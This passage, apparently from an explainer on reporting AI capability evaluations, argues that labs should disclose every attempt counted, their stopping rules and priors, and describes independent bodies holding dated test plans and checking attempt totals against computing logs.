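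| The result that would have led to the opposite verdict | The lab can move its threshold after seeing the scores. |

The first item is the most important because no other item on the list can make up for attempts left out of the counts. With complete counts, a reader can correct for a prior they reject, even if the lab never wrote down a stopping rule.

A lab can report this briefly. The lab whose model succeeded twice in its first batch could write: "We planned 20 attempts. The model succeeded twice, so we ran 20 more with the same set-up and saw no further successes. Our estimate uses all 40. We would have stopped at 20 if the model had not succeeded. We saw no alarms or other unusual behaviour." The lab could add its prior and its rule for clearing a model in another two sentences.

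Some details may be too sensitive to publish. STREAM lets a developer leave them out if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them publicly. The same body could hold a dated copy of the testing plan, so the lab cannot rewrite it afterwards.

It could also check the total number of attempts against the lab's computing logs. That number is rarely sensitive, and outsiders have no other way to confirm it. The check would have to include informal trials, because otherwise a lab could run its first batch before the official test begins without having to report it.
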